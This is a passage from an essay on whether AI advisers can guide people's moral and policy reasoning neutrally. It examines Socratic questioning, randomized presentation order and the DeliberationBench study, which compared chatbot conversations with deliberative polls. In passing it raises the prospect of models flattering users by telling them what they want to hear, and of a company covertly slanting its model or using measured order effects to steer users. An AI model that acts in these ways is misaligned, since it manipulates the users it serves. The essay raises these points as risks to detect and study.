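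But she might accept either order once she knew the effects of both. Both would then pass the test, and the adviser would still have to pick one. It could reduce the problem by actually telling her about the effect, so that she could allow for it, although people who know about order effects still show them.

The timing of the adviser's question also matters. Before the conversation, she might refuse any influence that would lead her to oppose deletion. Afterwards, she might be grateful for it, because she now believes that deletion is killing. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls a similar difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that tries to serve a user's values has to decide whether to keep to the original ones or follow them as they change. For instance, a lapsed vegetarian who says she no longer objects to eating meat may have changed her mind or may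 be making excuses.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason about such changes together, and that the adviser ask for a fuller justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. This should catch some excuses, but it would also make gradual changes easier than sudden ones, and an adviser that steers someone usually does so gradually.

### Methods of neutral advising

Designers have proposed several methods of advising people without directing them, and each leaves the adviser with choices that could affect the conclusion.

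| Method | What the adviser still chooses |
|---|---|
| Socratic questioning | Which beliefs to question, and when to stop |
| A survey of all positions | Which positions count as reasonable, and how to divide and describe them |
| Random order | Which points to shuffle, and their wording |
| Several disagreeing advisers | What each says, while the organiser chooses the advisers |
| Answering only what someone asks | How literally to interpret the question |

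Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, offer the most detailed proposal. They object to advisers that calculate a recommendation from a user's values, because the user then only has to accept or reject it and learns little about reasoning. Their assistant would have no preset values, and the user would give the first answer and make the final decision. In between, the assistant would check her facts, point out unclear concepts and faulty logic, and tell her about the main ethical theories. It could also warn her that she was too tired or hungry to think well.

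Suppose the panel member tells this assistant that deleting one copy isn't killing, because the other survives. The assistant could ask whether she would mind dying if someone with all her memories lived on. It could also ask whether deleting one of two identical files destroys what is written in them. Both questions test her reasoning, but the one about her own death would probably make her doubt her answer, while the one about files would probably make her more confident. Lang doubts that a Socratic AI could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises.

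Some of the assistant's other functions involve moral judgments too. Lara and Deckers want experts in ethics to help it clarify concepts such as "person" and "death", which people disagree about in the case of the two copies. They want it to ask the user for an ultimate criterion that makes her judgments consistent, which is harder to supply if she thinks happiness and respect matter independently. They also suggest that it alert her when she departs greatly from common sense or the law. In a society that accepted slavery, such alerts would have put extra pressure on slavery's critics.

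An assistant can favor one side by choosing which beliefs to question, even if, as defenders could reply, people on every side accept the rules of logic it enforces. Suppose the member has five beliefs that support protection and five that oppose it, and gives up 30% of the beliefs she has to defend. If the assistant questions only the supporting beliefs, she will keep an average of 3.5 of them and all five opposing ones. Questioning all ten would avoid this imbalance, at least when someone can list them.

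Surveying every position would make it harder for the adviser to hide an alternative. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, and warn that it can overload readers and create false balance. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who left "reasonable" vague, so the adviser has to decide which positions qualify. Companies' rules on contested questions require the same judgment.

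An adviser can avoid choosing which conclusion to favor by randomizing the order in which it presents considerations. Suppose 60% of people conclude that deletion is killing when they hear about the experiences first, and 40% do when they hear about the memories first. If the adviser uses one order for all forty panel members, it can expect 24 of them to call deletion killing if the experiences come first, or 16 if the memories do. If it gives each order to half the members, it can expect 20. But the order still determines some members' conclusions, and a person thinking alone gets only one order. If the panel hears the adviser together, one random choice of order affects every member.

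Randomising the order also lets the operator of a popular chatbot measure how much it affects users' conclusions, which a single panel has too few members to do. The operator could publish the results so that users know which conclusions depend on the order, or use the results to steer users.

A panel could also consult several advisers that disagree, so that each supplies what the others leave out. Fisher and colleagues list diversity among AI systems as one way to approximate neutrality. The organiser would still have to decide which disagreements to represent. Two advisers that disagree about whether deleting a copy is killing might both assume that the answer settles whether the law should forbid it.

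An adviser that answers only what people ask leaves their assumptions in place, even though this approach seems the most modest. If the member asks whether deletion would hurt the copy, the adviser might truthfully answer "no", and she might conclude that deletion does no harm. Adding that a painless death can still be bad would go beyond her question. Fisher and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools. An adviser that replies with the current share may seem to endorse that share, although it has only stated a fact.

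### Comparing AI influence with human deliberation

If advisers can't avoid influencing people, researchers can ask whether their influence resembles that of a process people already regard as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again.

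Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

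For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion after these conversations with that in the original poll. The two changes tended to go in the same direction, both for proposals about American policy (*p* = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it.

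The conversations did not reproduce every effect of the polls. The polls reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the conversations left it almost unchanged. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, whereas the polls had brought them closer together. This increase was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but their analysis doesn't confirm this.

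The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some of them much more than others. This is some evidence that the choice of model makes little difference to people's opinions on these topics. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed moderate differences. All six models could also share a slant.

An adviser could match the polls' average changes and still steer people substantially. A correlation across proposals stays the same if the adviser raises support for every proposal by an extra point, or if it doubles every change. The correlation would also hardly fall if a company slanted its model on one of the 65 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences on individual proposals, especially where the model's influence would benefit the company that made it.

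An average can also hide opposite changes. If half the people who talked with an AI became four points more favourable to a proposal and half became two points less favourable, the average change would be one point, the same as in a poll where everyone became one point more favourable. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They treat a missing or negative correlation with the polls as a reason for concern, but they don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

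### Whether human deliberation is a fair standard

Deliberative polls have advantages as a standard. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that balanced information and discussion with opponents are good ways to think about taxes. Participants also hear objections from people who hold the opposing view, which doesn't happen in a conversation with one chatbot.

But the polls involve most of the same choices that let an AI adviser steer people. Experts select the facts in the briefing materials, and somebody words the proposals and decides which topics to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make these choices from a "view from nowhere". Kroner Dale and colleagues say they have to assume that a different random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way. If that assumption is wrong, an AI model that departs from a poll's results may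 only be departing from the views of the people who happened to attend. Running the same poll with several samples and sets of briefing materials would show how much its results vary.

People can also deliberate carefully and still reach a bad conclusion. If an adviser gave someone a good argument that a poll's participants had missed, the comparison would count against the adviser. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend examining such cases one by one. Researchers could check a factual mistake against the evidence, but on a moral question they would have to judge the argument themselves.

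The standard is hardest to apply to new questions. Hewitt and colleagues left out issues such as immigration because the relevant information had changed within a few years of the most recent poll. For a question as new as whether to delete copies of digital minds, there is no set of old polls to use. New polls could supply a standard, but only if participants deliberated without AI advisers. Otherwise researchers would be comparing one adviser's influence with another's.
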